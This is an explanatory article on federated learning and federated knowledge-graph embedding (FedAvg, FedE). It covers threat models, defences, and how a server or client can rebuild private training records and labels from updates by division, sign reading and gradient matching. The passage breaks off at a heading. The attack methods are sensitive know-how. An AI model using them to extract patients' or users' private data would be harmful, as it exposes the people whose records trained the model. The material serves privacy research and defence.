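# Privacy attacks and defences in federated learning and federated knowledge graphs

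## What clients send in federated learning and in a shared knowledge graph model

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without gathering their data in one place. Each party, or *client*, trains on its own records and sends the resulting numbers, its *update*, to a central *server*. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and returns it to the clients for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it. Clients compute their updates from private records, and an attacker can sometimes recover those records from an update, so anyone securing a federated system needs to know exactly what the clients send.

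Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records. Every record has the same fields (age, diagnoses, test results) and a note of whether the patient came back as an emergency within a month. The hospitals want one classifier that estimates this risk for a new patient. Confidentiality rules stop them from merging the records, and no hospital has enough to train the classifier alone. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) cites a real example, work on brain tumours in which no single site held enough data to train on.

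### One round of training

The classifier is a list of numbers, its weights *w*. Its *loss* measures how wrong its predictions are on a set of records, and the *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss grows as that weight grows. Moving every weight a little against its gradient therefore improves the predictions a little. In the simplest federated scheme, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a round with the three hospitals goes like this:

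1. The server sends the current weights wₜ to every hospital.
2. Hospital k computes gₖ, the gradient of the loss averaged over all nₖ of its records.
3. Each hospital sends its gₖ to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients, counting each hospital in proportion to its share of the n = 10,000 records, and takes one step of size η, the learning rate:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

That weighted average equals the gradient a single computer would get from all 10,000 records, so keeping the records apart does not reduce accuracy here. For example, if a model has one weight, currently 1.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients from Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and −0.5, then the average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.2, and the new weight is 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

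The hospitals could equally take the step themselves. Hospital 1 moves to 0.8, Hospital 2 to 0.9 and Hospital 3 to 1.05. Each sends its new weight, and the server's weighted average is again 0.98. Once the clients do the stepping, nothing forces them to stop at one step. They can take many before they report, and the server then averages the weights they arrive at:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wᵏₜ₊₁

McMahan and colleagues called this federated averaging, or FedAvg. Three settings control it: the fraction of clients that train in each round, the number of passes E that each client makes over its data, and the batch size B. Client k takes E·nₖ/B steps per round. With five passes in batches of 50, Hospital 1 takes 100 steps and Hospital 3 takes 600. With one pass and each client's whole dataset as a single batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD.

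Under FedSGD, each client sends the server a gradient computed at weights the server knows. Under FedAvg, the client takes several training steps and sends back its updated weights. For plain gradient descent, the difference between the weights the server sent and those it received is the learning rate η times the sum of the client's gradients. Each gradient after the first is computed at weights that only the client had, which makes it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the client's records.

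Averaging separately trained networks can work when they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg meets this condition because the server sends the same weights to all participating clients at the start of each round.

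FedAvg has clients do more training between uploads to reduce communication, since a phone has plenty of idle computing power but a slow upload link. With the digit images spread evenly over 100 clients, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg, with five passes in batches of ten, needed 20. On a next-word task with more than 500,000 clients, each holding one author's public posts, FedAvg matched in 35 rounds what took FedSGD 820. The gains shrink when clients hold different kinds of data. When most clients had images of only two digits, the same FedAvg settings took 229 rounds, compared with 483 for FedSGD, and three of the eight FedAvg settings tested were slower than FedSGD. Hospitals' data can also differ in this way, since a children's hospital and a cancer centre see different patients. Still, FedAvg remains the most widely used way of combining updates, according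 to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025).

### Three hospitals or a million phones

The same formulas are used in two different settings. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls a federation of organisations *cross-silo* and a federation of phones or similar devices *cross-device*. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion clients. A phone typically joins only while charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, and the server cannot contact a particular phone. Designers expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to drop out.

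If a million phones train a keyboard model over 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 phones in each round, a phone takes part once on average, and its update makes up about a thousandth of that round's average. Over the same number of rounds, each hospital takes part 1,000 times, and its update makes up a tenth, three tenths or six tenths of the average, depending on the hospital. Each hospital therefore sends the server 1,000 successive updates computed from the same patients.

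In real phone federations, participation is uneven. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese language model in Google's Android keyboard. The company's older system trained the model over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, a little over twice each on average. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server.

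### What "the data never leave" means

McMahan and colleagues proposed federated learning because phones hold data too private to collect centrally, such as photos, messages and everything people type, including passwords. They presented it as an application of data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task needs. The server has no reason to keep an update after applying it, and the data centre holds no store of raw records for an attacker to steal.

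This is a real benefit for the three hospitals. The records stay on each hospital's own systems, under its own access rules, and no partner can quietly reuse them for something else. But the hospitals still send out numbers that depend on those records. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that clients still have to place some trust in the server, and argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. That is correct, but an update can contain nearly as much. They give an example in a footnote. In a simple model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of a user's gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

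Regulators have been cautious. The European Union briefing tells developers not to assume that the exchanged data or the finished model are anonymous, and asks for a case-by-case analysis, though it expects that rebuilding the original training data will in most cases be hard and perhaps impossible. In the United Kingdom, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) asks organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe gradients, follow the model's changes over time, pick out a single client's update or manipulate the model. Some research papers are less careful. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in the background section of their survey that weight changes "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", but the survey later catalogues attacks that extract such information.

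The slogan "the data never leave the device" is no longer literally true for Google's keyboard. In the new system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt the training data and upload them. A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a server's processor whose contents the operator cannot read, decrypts the data and does the training. Before uploading, each phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process its data. Daly and colleagues justify this with a definition of federated learning that Google researchers proposed in 2024, based on the client's control over its data and over the programs that use them. The new system would not be federated learning under the definition in Avent and colleagues, which requires raw data to stay where they are. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that the sealed hardware has known weaknesses. An engineer who is told that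 the data never leave should therefore ask what does leave, in what form, and who can read it.

### Knowledge graphs, triples and embeddings

The hospitals' second project is to pool what they know about patients, drugs and diseases. Each hospital stores its knowledge as a *knowledge graph*, a collection of facts written as *triples* of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (patient 17, diagnosed with, type 2 diabetes) or (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). These graphs have gaps. Hospital 1 may know a patient's diagnoses while Hospital 2 knows the same patient's drugs, so each could fill some of its gaps by learning from the other.

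Software fills such gaps by doing arithmetic on *embeddings*, the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model learns for each entity and each relation. A *score function* takes the three vectors of a triple and returns one number, which is higher for a more plausible triple. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, presents the simplest approach, TransE, which treats a relation as a movement from one point to another. Training aims to position the entities so that the head vector plus the relation vector equals the tail vector.

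In a two-dimensional example, let patient 17 be at (0.2, 0.1) and let "diagnosed with" be the vector (0.5, 0.3). Adding them gives (0.7, 0.4). If type 2 diabetes is at (0.7, 0.4), the distance is zero and the triple gets the best possible score. If asthma is at (0.1, 0.9), the distance is about 0.78 and the score is −0.78, so the model rates asthma as a much less likely diagnosis. Subtracting the patient's vector from the diabetes vector gives the vector for "diagnosed with", which is one way entity vectors can leak facts.

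Real models use far longer vectors. With 128 numbers per vector, TransE learns about two million numbers on FB15k-237, a standard test graph, according to *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023). Most work on federated knowledge graphs uses TransE or one of three alternatives. Below, **h**, **r** and **t** are the head, relation and tail vectors.

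| Model | Score | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖ | Start at the head, move by the relation, and measure how far you are from the tail. |
| RotatE | −‖**h** ∘ **r** − **t**‖, complex numbers, every entry of **r** of length 1 | Turn each coordinate of the head by the relation's angle, and measure how far you are from the tail. |
| DistMult | Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | Multiply the three vectors entry by entry and add up. The score is high when head and tail agree on the entries the relation weights positively. |
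| ComplEx | Re(Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ), complex numbers | As DistMult, but each entry has a direction as well as a size, so the order of head and tail matters. |

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, Re takes the real part of a complex number, and the bar over t flips the sign of t's imaginary part.

The formulas differ in which relations they can represent. DistMult gives (metformin, treats, diabetes) and (diabetes, treats, metformin) the same score because multiplication ignores order. ComplEx can score them differently because each coordinate contributes the product of the three sizes times the cosine of (head angle + relation angle − tail angle), which generally changes when head and tail are swapped. TransE has trouble with relations that hold both ways, such as "interacts with" between two drugs. In that case, **h** + **r** = **t** and **t** + **r** = **h** together force **r** to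 be zero, which puts both drugs at the same point. RotatE can represent such a relation as a half turn, since two half turns lead back to the start. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, designed it to capture symmetric, one-way, inverse and chained relations within one model. Every relation entry must have length 1, a rule that *RatE* (2020) includes in its statement of the formula, so the relation rotates without stretching.

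### A round of FedE

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FedE*, adapted federated averaging to these vectors. They start from the observation that different organisations' graphs mention many of the same entities while recording different facts about them. Before any training, each hospital sends the server a list of the entities in its graph. The server merges the lists into one table with a row per distinct entity, notes which hospital has which rows, and fills the table with random vectors. For patients this only works if the hospitals share an identifier. Each round then has four steps:

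1. The server sends each hospital the rows for that hospital's entities.
2. The hospital trains on its own triples for a few passes, adjusting the entity vectors and its own relation vectors. Training raises the scores of true triples and lowers those of false ones, which the hospital makes by putting a wrong entity in the tail position. Chen and colleagues used 256 false triples for each true one.
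3. The hospital uploads its entity vectors. Its triples and relation vectors stay where they are.
4. The server replaces each row with the average of the versions it received, counting only hospitals that have the entity.

If Sᵢ is the set of hospitals whose graph contains entity i, and eᵢᶜ is hospital c's version of that entity's vector, the last step is

eᵢ ← (1 / |Sᵢ|) · Σ_{c ∈ Sᵢ} eᵢᶜ

Unlike FedAvg, this weights every hospital equally, however many triples it has. Suppose patient 17 has attended Hospitals 1 and 2, which upload (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3) for that patient. The server stores their average, (0.3, 0.2), and returns it to both. Type 2 diabetes occurs in all three graphs, so its row is an average of three vectors. If only Hospital 3 has treated a patient, that patient's row is Hospital 3's own vector, which the server sees unblended.

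After the last round, each hospital also trains an ordinary model on its own graph alone, and a small linear classifier learns to combine the two models' scores.

Later work found that this design leaks private information, although Chen and colleagues had concluded that it guarantees data privacy because no other client can infer the triples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation*, point out that the matching step alone reveals every entity's identity to the server, which in the hospitals' case means the server learns who is a patient where. They, like Hu and colleagues, also recovered individual facts from the entity vectors.

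### Link prediction and mean reciprocal rank

The usual test of a knowledge graph model is *link prediction*. The tester hides some true triples, then has the model complete them from partial triples such as (patient 17, diagnosed with, ?). The model scores every entity as a possible tail, and the entities are sorted by score. The tester removes any other answers that the graph already lists as true, so that a patient's second diagnosis does not count as a mistake, and then records the rank of the correct answer.

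*Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of 1/position of the right answer over all the questions. If the right answers to three questions come 1st, 4th and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. A perfect model scores 1. Changes near the top of the list affect MRR most. Moving an answer from 2nd to 1st place adds 0.5 to that question's score, while moving one from 100th to 50th adds 0.01.

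By this measure, sharing entity vectors helps. Chen and colleagues split FB15k-237 among three clients by relation, so each client had different kinds of fact. With TransE, the first client reached an MRR of 0.504 on its own graph alone and 0.548 with FedE. Pooling all the triples gave 0.542. It looks odd that FedE beat full pooling, but this is probably partly due to its final combining step, which the pooled model did not have. Across the three clients, that step raised the average MRR from 0.443 to 0.454.

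The three hospitals would all record diagnoses and prescriptions, so their case is closer to the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who assigned triples to clients at random. On DDB14, a disease database used as one of the test graphs, FedE raised the MRR from 0.421 to 0.457 with TransE and five clients. With twenty clients, each holding a much smaller share of the graph, the MRR rose from 0.204 to 0.296.

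## Deciding who the attacker is and what they can see

An engineer has to decide who the attacker is before choosing protections. For example, encrypting the hospitals' updates does nothing against someone who only queries the finished classifier. A *threat model* is a description of who might attack, what they can see and what they can change. According to the survey *Federated Learning Privacy* (2024), it makes sense to discuss attacks and defences only once the threat model is known. Suppose the three hospitals hire a commercial company, the coordinator, to run their server.

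### Who could attack, and what each one sees

The coordinator may be *honest-but-curious*, meaning that it follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. In each round it sees the weights it sent out, every hospital's update with the hospital's name attached, and the record counts it needs for the weighted average, and it can keep copies of all of these. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on an attack by such a server, notes that the hospitals cannot detect it because it changes nothing.

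Researchers use the label "honest-but-curious" loosely. In *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a passive attacker sees only the averaged gradient. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees each client's own update, which is far more revealing. The server in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) also counts as honest-but-curious, although it designs the model, including trainable components that make clients' images easier to recover. Readers of an attack paper should check what the server receives and who designed the model.

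A *malicious* server sees the same things, but it can also alter the model's weights or structure before sending it out, choose which clients take part, and send one client a different model from the rest. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* that it can attack a few chosen users in a few chosen rounds and train normally otherwise, so the shared model still works well.

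A *curious client* sees the shared model in every round it joins, and it knows its own update. In the previous section's one-weight example, the weight moved from 1.0 to 0.98 at a learning rate of 0.1, so Hospital 1 can work out that the average gradient was 0.2. Its own share was 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the other two hospitals' shares must add up to zero, but Hospital 1 can't tell what each share was. If there were only one other hospital, Hospital 1 could work out that hospital's gradient exactly.

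The same subtraction works on shared entity vectors. Hospital 1 uploaded (0.2, 0.1) for patient 17 and got back the average, (0.3, 0.2). If it knows that exactly one other hospital has this patient, that hospital's vector must have been (0.4, 0.3).

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that an attacker could use the local model weights to rebuild another participant's private information, though not easily, and the project was not extended. *Threats to Federated Learning* listed rebuilding training inputs as something only a server could do, but Wilson's thesis, *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, shows that a curious client can do it too.

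A *malicious client* sees what a curious client sees, but can also upload anything. The other clients train the resulting model in the next round, so a malicious client can influence their updates as well as damage the model. *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) distinguishes a milder case, the *forger*, who follows the protocol but may feed it invented data. For example, a hospital might pad its dataset with made-up patients.

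Attackers can also *collude*. If Hospitals 1 and 2 pool what they know, they can subtract both their shares from the average, which leaves 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3. Dividing by Hospital 3's weight of 0.6 gives its exact gradient, −0.5, without any help from the coordinator. Cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates cannot prevent this. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes more generally that if the aggregator colludes with all but one client, that client's data are exposed. The protocol in *VFEFL* (2025) therefore requires at least two honest clients, so in a federation of three at most one hospital can be dishonest.

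An *outsider* gets only the finished model. Some outsiders can only send it inputs and read its predictions (*black-box* access), while others have its weights (*white-box* access). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) also lists the engineers and analysts who commission the training and may see several versions of the model from runs with different settings.

### What the attacker wants

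The most serious goal is to rebuild a real patient's record, with their age, diagnoses and test results. An attacker may instead seek only the *labels*, which here means whether each patient came back as an emergency. Labels can be sensitive on their own. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, a survey with experiments, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that existing attacks can count how many records in an update carry each label.

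In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That can be harmless for a general hospital, but in a clinical trial, the example in *User-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2020), taking part can reveal the person's illness. The attacker may also try to find which client held the record. If Hospital 3 were a cancer centre, learning that it had treated someone would nearly reveal the diagnosis.

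Attackers can also try to infer a property of a client's whole dataset, such as the share of Hospital 2's patients who have HIV. A related attack, attribute inference, fills in a missing field for one person whose other details the attacker already has.

The table below mainly involves two defences. *Secure aggregation* shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one record ("record noise") or about everything one client contributed ("client noise"). Noise that the server adds to the average protects against other clients and outsiders, but not against the server, which has already seen the updates. Noise that clients add before uploading protects against the server too, but usually reduces accuracy more.

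| Attacker | Rebuild records or labels | Infer membership | Infer a trait of a client's data | Find which client held a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Secure aggregation | Secure aggregation, plus record noise from clients | Secure aggregation, plus client noise from clients | Secure aggregation |
| Malicious server | Clients inspect the model, and add record noise | Record noise from clients | Client noise from clients | Record noise from clients |
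| Curious client | Record noise from the server | Record noise from the server | Client noise from the server | Record noise from the server |
| Malicious client | As above, with every update clipped | As above, with every update clipped | As above, with every update clipped | As above, with every update clipped |
| Server colluding with clients | Record noise from each honest client | Record noise from each honest client | Client noise from each honest client | Record noise from each honest client |
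| Outsider with the finished model | Record noise from the server | Record noise from the server | Client noise from the server | Record noise from the server |

For hospitals, protection is weakest in the trait column. Client noise would have to hide the whole contribution of Hospital 3, which supplies 60% of the data, and that much noise would probably ruin the classifier.

### How much the attacker already knows

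Two attackers in the same role can have very different prior knowledge. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions behind published reconstruction attacks by how hard they would be for a real attacker to satisfy.

| Level | What the attacker has | Du and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the size of each input and the number of records | Easy to get |
| 1 | General regularities, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar | Easy to get |
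| 2 | The distribution of the client's data, enough to train a generator of similar records | Strong assumption |
| 3 | The client's training settings: learning rate, passes, batch size, optimiser | Strong assumption |
| 4 | Batch-normalisation statistics, the averages and variances that some networks compute inside their layers for each batch | Strong assumption |
| 5 | The power to tamper with the model or the protocol | Over-assumed |

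An attack result means little until we know what the attacker could see. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 evaluation by Huang and colleagues of attacks by honest servers. Without the batch-normalisation statistics and the labels, all the attacks were limited to batches of fewer than 32 low-resolution images, and they failed on high-resolution images even with a batch of one. Sharp reconstructions by an attacker who has that information are therefore little evidence of the risk to a system that withholds it.

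The ranking depends on the deployment, though. Du and colleagues put training settings at level 3 because clients don't have to disclose them, but a coordinator that supplies the hospitals' training software already knows the batch size and learning rate. Level 2 may not be much harder, since suitable public datasets exist for several tasks, as *GUIDE* notes.

A higher level does not include the ones below it. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* (2026) tampers with the weights, which puts it at level 5, but it has no sample of similar data and knows only the range of each input feature.

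Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, avoid this problem by treating the attacker's behaviour and knowledge separately. From 107 publications they derive eight threat models in four groups: a passive server, a passive server with auxiliary knowledge, an active server, and an active server with a *surrogate* dataset that resembles the clients' data. *GUIDE* belongs in the second group and *No More Guessing* in the third. They add that attacks using surrogate data depend on how closely those data match the client's, and that nobody has analysed this systematically.

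Both surveys concentrate on the server. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) adds malicious clients, including fake ones that help the server isolate a victim. All three deal with reconstruction, so the list of actors in Kairouz and colleagues is more useful to someone worried about membership inference or outsiders. It makes sense for the hospitals to pick the attacker's role from that list first, then use Du and colleagues' levels to write down what that attacker would know.

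### Would a server really tamper with the model?

Boenisch and colleagues think the company running the server, or a rogue employee there, is the same attacker that federated learning is meant to defend against by leaving data on people's devices. Garov and colleagues add that someone else could compromise an honest company's server. An attacker who controls the server can tamper with the model to recover training data. By altering only the weights, Boenisch and colleagues perfectly recovered more than half of the images from batches of 100.

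Du and colleagues consider tampering unrealistic because clients would notice it. Valadi and colleagues also set it aside, on the grounds that most deployed systems assume an honest-but-curious server and that clients can detect and counter tampering separately. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that no such attack can be both highly effective and well hidden under realistic conditions. For example, if a server inserts an extra layer, standard software reports an error or ignores the layer, because the client's copy of the model does not have it.

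Researchers have disagreed about whether clients can detect tampering attacks. Garov and colleagues agreed that clients could detect every earlier attack, but only now that the methods are known, and warned that such attacks remain a threat when new. They then built SEER, which produces its malicious weights by ordinary training instead of by hand, and recovered images from batches of up to 512. Wang and Li replied that SEER relies on batch normalisation and on clients taking a single training step, neither of which is typical of real federations. Later, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested SEER and three other recent attacks and found that clients could detect them with lightweight checks for improbable weights and for unusual behaviour in the loss and gradients.

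That is good evidence that clients can catch a tampering server, but not that they will. *No More Guessing* assumes that clients train on whatever they receive without checking it, and this still holds for clients that run no checks. The checks also suit some clients better than others, because Carletti and colleagues assume that a client keeps the model it trained in the last round it joined. A hospital has one from the previous round. A phone that takes part twice in 38 days has none the first time and, at best, an old one the second.

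The United Kingdom's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), says it is often very hard to know whether real attackers will be curious or fully malicious, and that guessing wrong can leave a system under-defended. The sceptics' argument depends on clients inspecting the model, so a federation whose clients don't inspect it should plan for a malicious server.

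### The three hospitals and the million phones

Applied to the two running cases, with 1,000 rounds of training in each and 1,000 phones per round, the roles look like this:

| Attacker | Three hospitals with a commercial coordinator | A million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Collects 1,000 updates from each named hospital. Use secure aggregation. | Collects about one update per phone. Secure aggregation hides it among 1,000. |
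| Malicious server | Bound by contract, and the hospitals can compare the models they received. | Phones cannot easily compare anything, and the server picks who takes part. Use noise from the phones and a server that outsiders can audit. |
| Curious client | A serious risk: each hospital sees an average with only two others in it, 1,000 times. Use record noise. | A small risk: one phone sees an average over 1,000, about once. |
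| Malicious client | Three known institutions with reputations to lose. Check the quality of their data. | Some phones will be malicious. Clip every update. |
| Collusion | Two hospitals are enough to expose the third. Each hospital must add its own noise. | The server would need to control almost every phone in a round, or invent them. |
| Outsider | Few people, if the classifier stays inside the hospitals. | Anyone who breaks into a phone has the whole model. Use client noise. |

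The hospitals mainly worry about one another and about a coordinator that can study years of updates unnoticed. Contracts discourage tampering, but they cannot stop a partner from subtracting numbers it legitimately holds to learn about the others' data. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the coordinator but leave that partner's view unchanged, so the hospitals also need to add noise.

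When the participants are phones, the main threats become the server operator and the members of the public who receive the finished model. Kairouz and colleagues explain that phones have no clear way to set up secure channels with each other except through the server, and must also trust it to choose participants fairly. A malicious server could simulate 999 phones alongside one real phone, then subtract the fake updates from the sum to recover the real phone's update, which defeats secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography.

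*Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) adopts a threat model between the extremes for systems of this size, in which the server is usually honest-but-curious but occasionally misbehaves, and a small fraction of devices are malicious. Kairouz and colleagues similarly describe a well-known operator that could cheat but would very probably be caught and suffer reputational, financial or legal harm. This is a reasonable assumption for a federation of phones only if someone outside the company can detect cheating.

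## How training data are rebuilt from a client's update

A server can sometimes recover a patient's record from an update by simple division. Take one neuron in the hospitals' classifier. It multiplies each field of a record **x** by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the *bias*) and outputs y = **w**·**x** + b. Let the neuron's *error* δ be the rate at which the loss grows as y grows. Raising the bias slightly raises y by the same amount, while raising a weight slightly raises y by that amount times the field it multiplies. So:

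gradient for the weights = δ**x**

gradient for the bias = δ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input **x**. Suppose Hospital 1 trains on a single patient whose record is (3, 5), and the error is −0.4. It sends the weight gradient (−1.2, −2.0) and the bias gradient −0.4, and the server divides the first by the second to get (3, 5). An honest-but-curious server can do this because it receives both gradients during normal training. The division fails only if the error is zero.

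Sending updated weights instead of gradients does not prevent this reconstruction, because the learning rate multiplies the weight and bias changes equally and cancels out in their ratio. If the hospital takes several plain gradient steps on the same patient, the weight change is proportional to the sum of the errors times **x** and the bias change to the sum of the errors, so their ratio is still **x**.

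Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the division works for any *fully connected* layer, one in which every neuron receives every input, wherever the layer is in the network. In most image classifiers, only the last layers are fully connected, so the server recovers the features that earlier layers computed, not the picture. A classifier for patient records usually starts with a fully connected layer, so the division recovers the record itself.

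### How a batch mixes the records

Now let Hospital 1 compute its gradient on two patients. The second has the record (1, 1) and an error of 0.2. The weight gradients add up to (−1.2 + 0.2, −2.0 + 0.2) = (−1.0, −1.8), and the bias gradients to −0.2. The server's division gives (5, 9), which is neither patient. (Averaging over the batch instead of adding would halve both gradients and leave the ratio alone.)

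In general the ratio is Σδᵢ**x**ᵢ / Σδᵢ, a weighted sum of the records in the batch. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the weights always add up to 1. Here they are 2 and −1, and 2 × (3, 5) − (1, 1) = (5, 9). Every neuron's ratio therefore lies on the straight line through the two records. If a second neuron has errors of 0.3 for both patients, its ratio is (2, 3). The server can draw a line through (5, 9) and (2, 3) and know that both patients' records lie on it, but not where.

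With three records the line becomes a plane, and in general the region is flat and has one dimension fewer than the number of records. Once the batch has more records than each record has fields, the region normally fills the whole space, so the server learns nothing from it. For example, if Hospital 1 averages over all 1,000 of its patients and each record has 50 fields, the server can't narrow down the records from the ratios alone.

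This protection is incomplete. Many networks pass each neuron's output through a *ReLU*, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a record that gives a neuron a negative output does not affect that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch gives a neuron a positive output, that neuron's ratio is exactly that record. Boenisch and colleagues found that this happens by chance even in large batches when the network begins with a fully connected layer, so a server that alters nothing can still recover some records, though fewer as the batch grows.

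### Reading the label

The gradient also reveals the label. The hospitals' classifier outputs a probability p that the patient will return as an emergency. With the usual *cross-entropy* loss, the output neuron's error is p − 1 for a patient who returned, which is always negative, and p for one who did not, which is always positive. If the neuron in the example is the output neuron, an error of −0.4 means the model gave a probability of 0.6 to a patient who returned, and an error of 0.2 means it gave a probability of 0.2 to one who did not.

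With several classes, each class has its own output neuron, and only the true class has a negative error. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can identify the label from this sign, using only the gradient from one record, for any differentiable model trained with cross-entropy on a single correct class per record. In a batch, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so attackers count labels instead of assigning them to patients.

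### Guessing until the gradients match

Division does not work on the convolutional layers of an image network, which slide small filters across the picture. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found another route for an honest-but-curious server:

1. Fill a dummy record and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Compute the gradient that the dummy pair would produce in the shared model.
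3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the one the client sent.
4. Change the dummy pair slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, and go back to step 2.

Unlike in ordinary training, the attacker holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts a dummy record to bring its gradient closer to the client's. When the two gradients agree, the dummy record is usually close to the real one.

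The method worked on images of handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. For text, Zhu and colleagues searched over word embeddings, then matched each resulting vector to the word with the nearest embedding. After 30 iterations, they had recovered nearly every word of three sentences from a conference's web page.

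*Deep Leakage from Gradients* tested its attack under favourable conditions. It replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function because the method needs second derivatives, removed a step that shrinks images between layers, and attacked networks with random, untrained weights. Batches were harder to rebuild because the same records in a different order produce the same gradient, which pulls the search towards several orderings at once. The attack rebuilt batches of up to eight records by updating one dummy record at a time.

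Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on realistic, trained networks. Their attacker looks for the image **x** that minimises

1 − ⟨g(**x**), g*⟩ / (‖g(**x**)‖ ‖g*‖) + α·TV(**x**)

where g* is the client's gradient and g(**x**) is the gradient of the guess. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. (−1.2, −2.0) and (−0.6, −1.0) have a cosine of 1, for instance, though one is twice as long as the other. Their argument is that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already handles the record, while its direction carries information about the record's content. TV stands for *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is small for smooth images and large for speckle, and α sets how much it counts.

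The results are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. On the small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 paper, the older method scored 46 dB and the new one 18. On a trained residual network, a standard modern design, the older method scored 7 dB and the new one 14. Tests of the separate ingredients can help anyone choosing an attack to run against their own system. The full method scored 20.1 dB on a trained 18-layer network. Replacing the cosine with squared distance lowered the score by 5 dB, and going back to the old optimiser lowered it by 15. Removing total variation lowered it by less than 0.2 dB.

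The attack also recovered some full-size photographs from a trained 152-layer network. It reconstructed two pictures of a fish clearly but recovered almost nothing of a picture of a black swan. When the gradient was averaged over 100 small images, only a few of the reconstructions were recognisable.

Later researchers have mostly tried to narrow the search. Bouros and Liavas keep the guesses on or near the flat region that contains the batch, which improved reconstructions in some settings. They also found that moderately overestimating the batch size generally does not harm the attack. *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that results early in training depend heavily on the model's starting weights. It traces this to changes in which gradient entries are zero. Its attack first matches the gradient's direction and its non-zero entries,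 then refines the sizes. On the starting weights that gave earlier attacks trouble, this raised reconstruction quality from 25.4 to 47.7 dB.

All these attacks can reconstruct the wrong data. Boenisch and colleagues say this happens because different batches can have nearly identical gradients and because each random start can lead to a different reconstruction. Large batches and many local steps make the problem worse. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call gradient matching the most practical kind of attack but its performance unsatisfactory. Patient records are harder to rebuild than photographs in one respect, because total variation doesn't help. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but a patient's age is a poor guide to the blood test in the next column.

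### Searching inside a generative model

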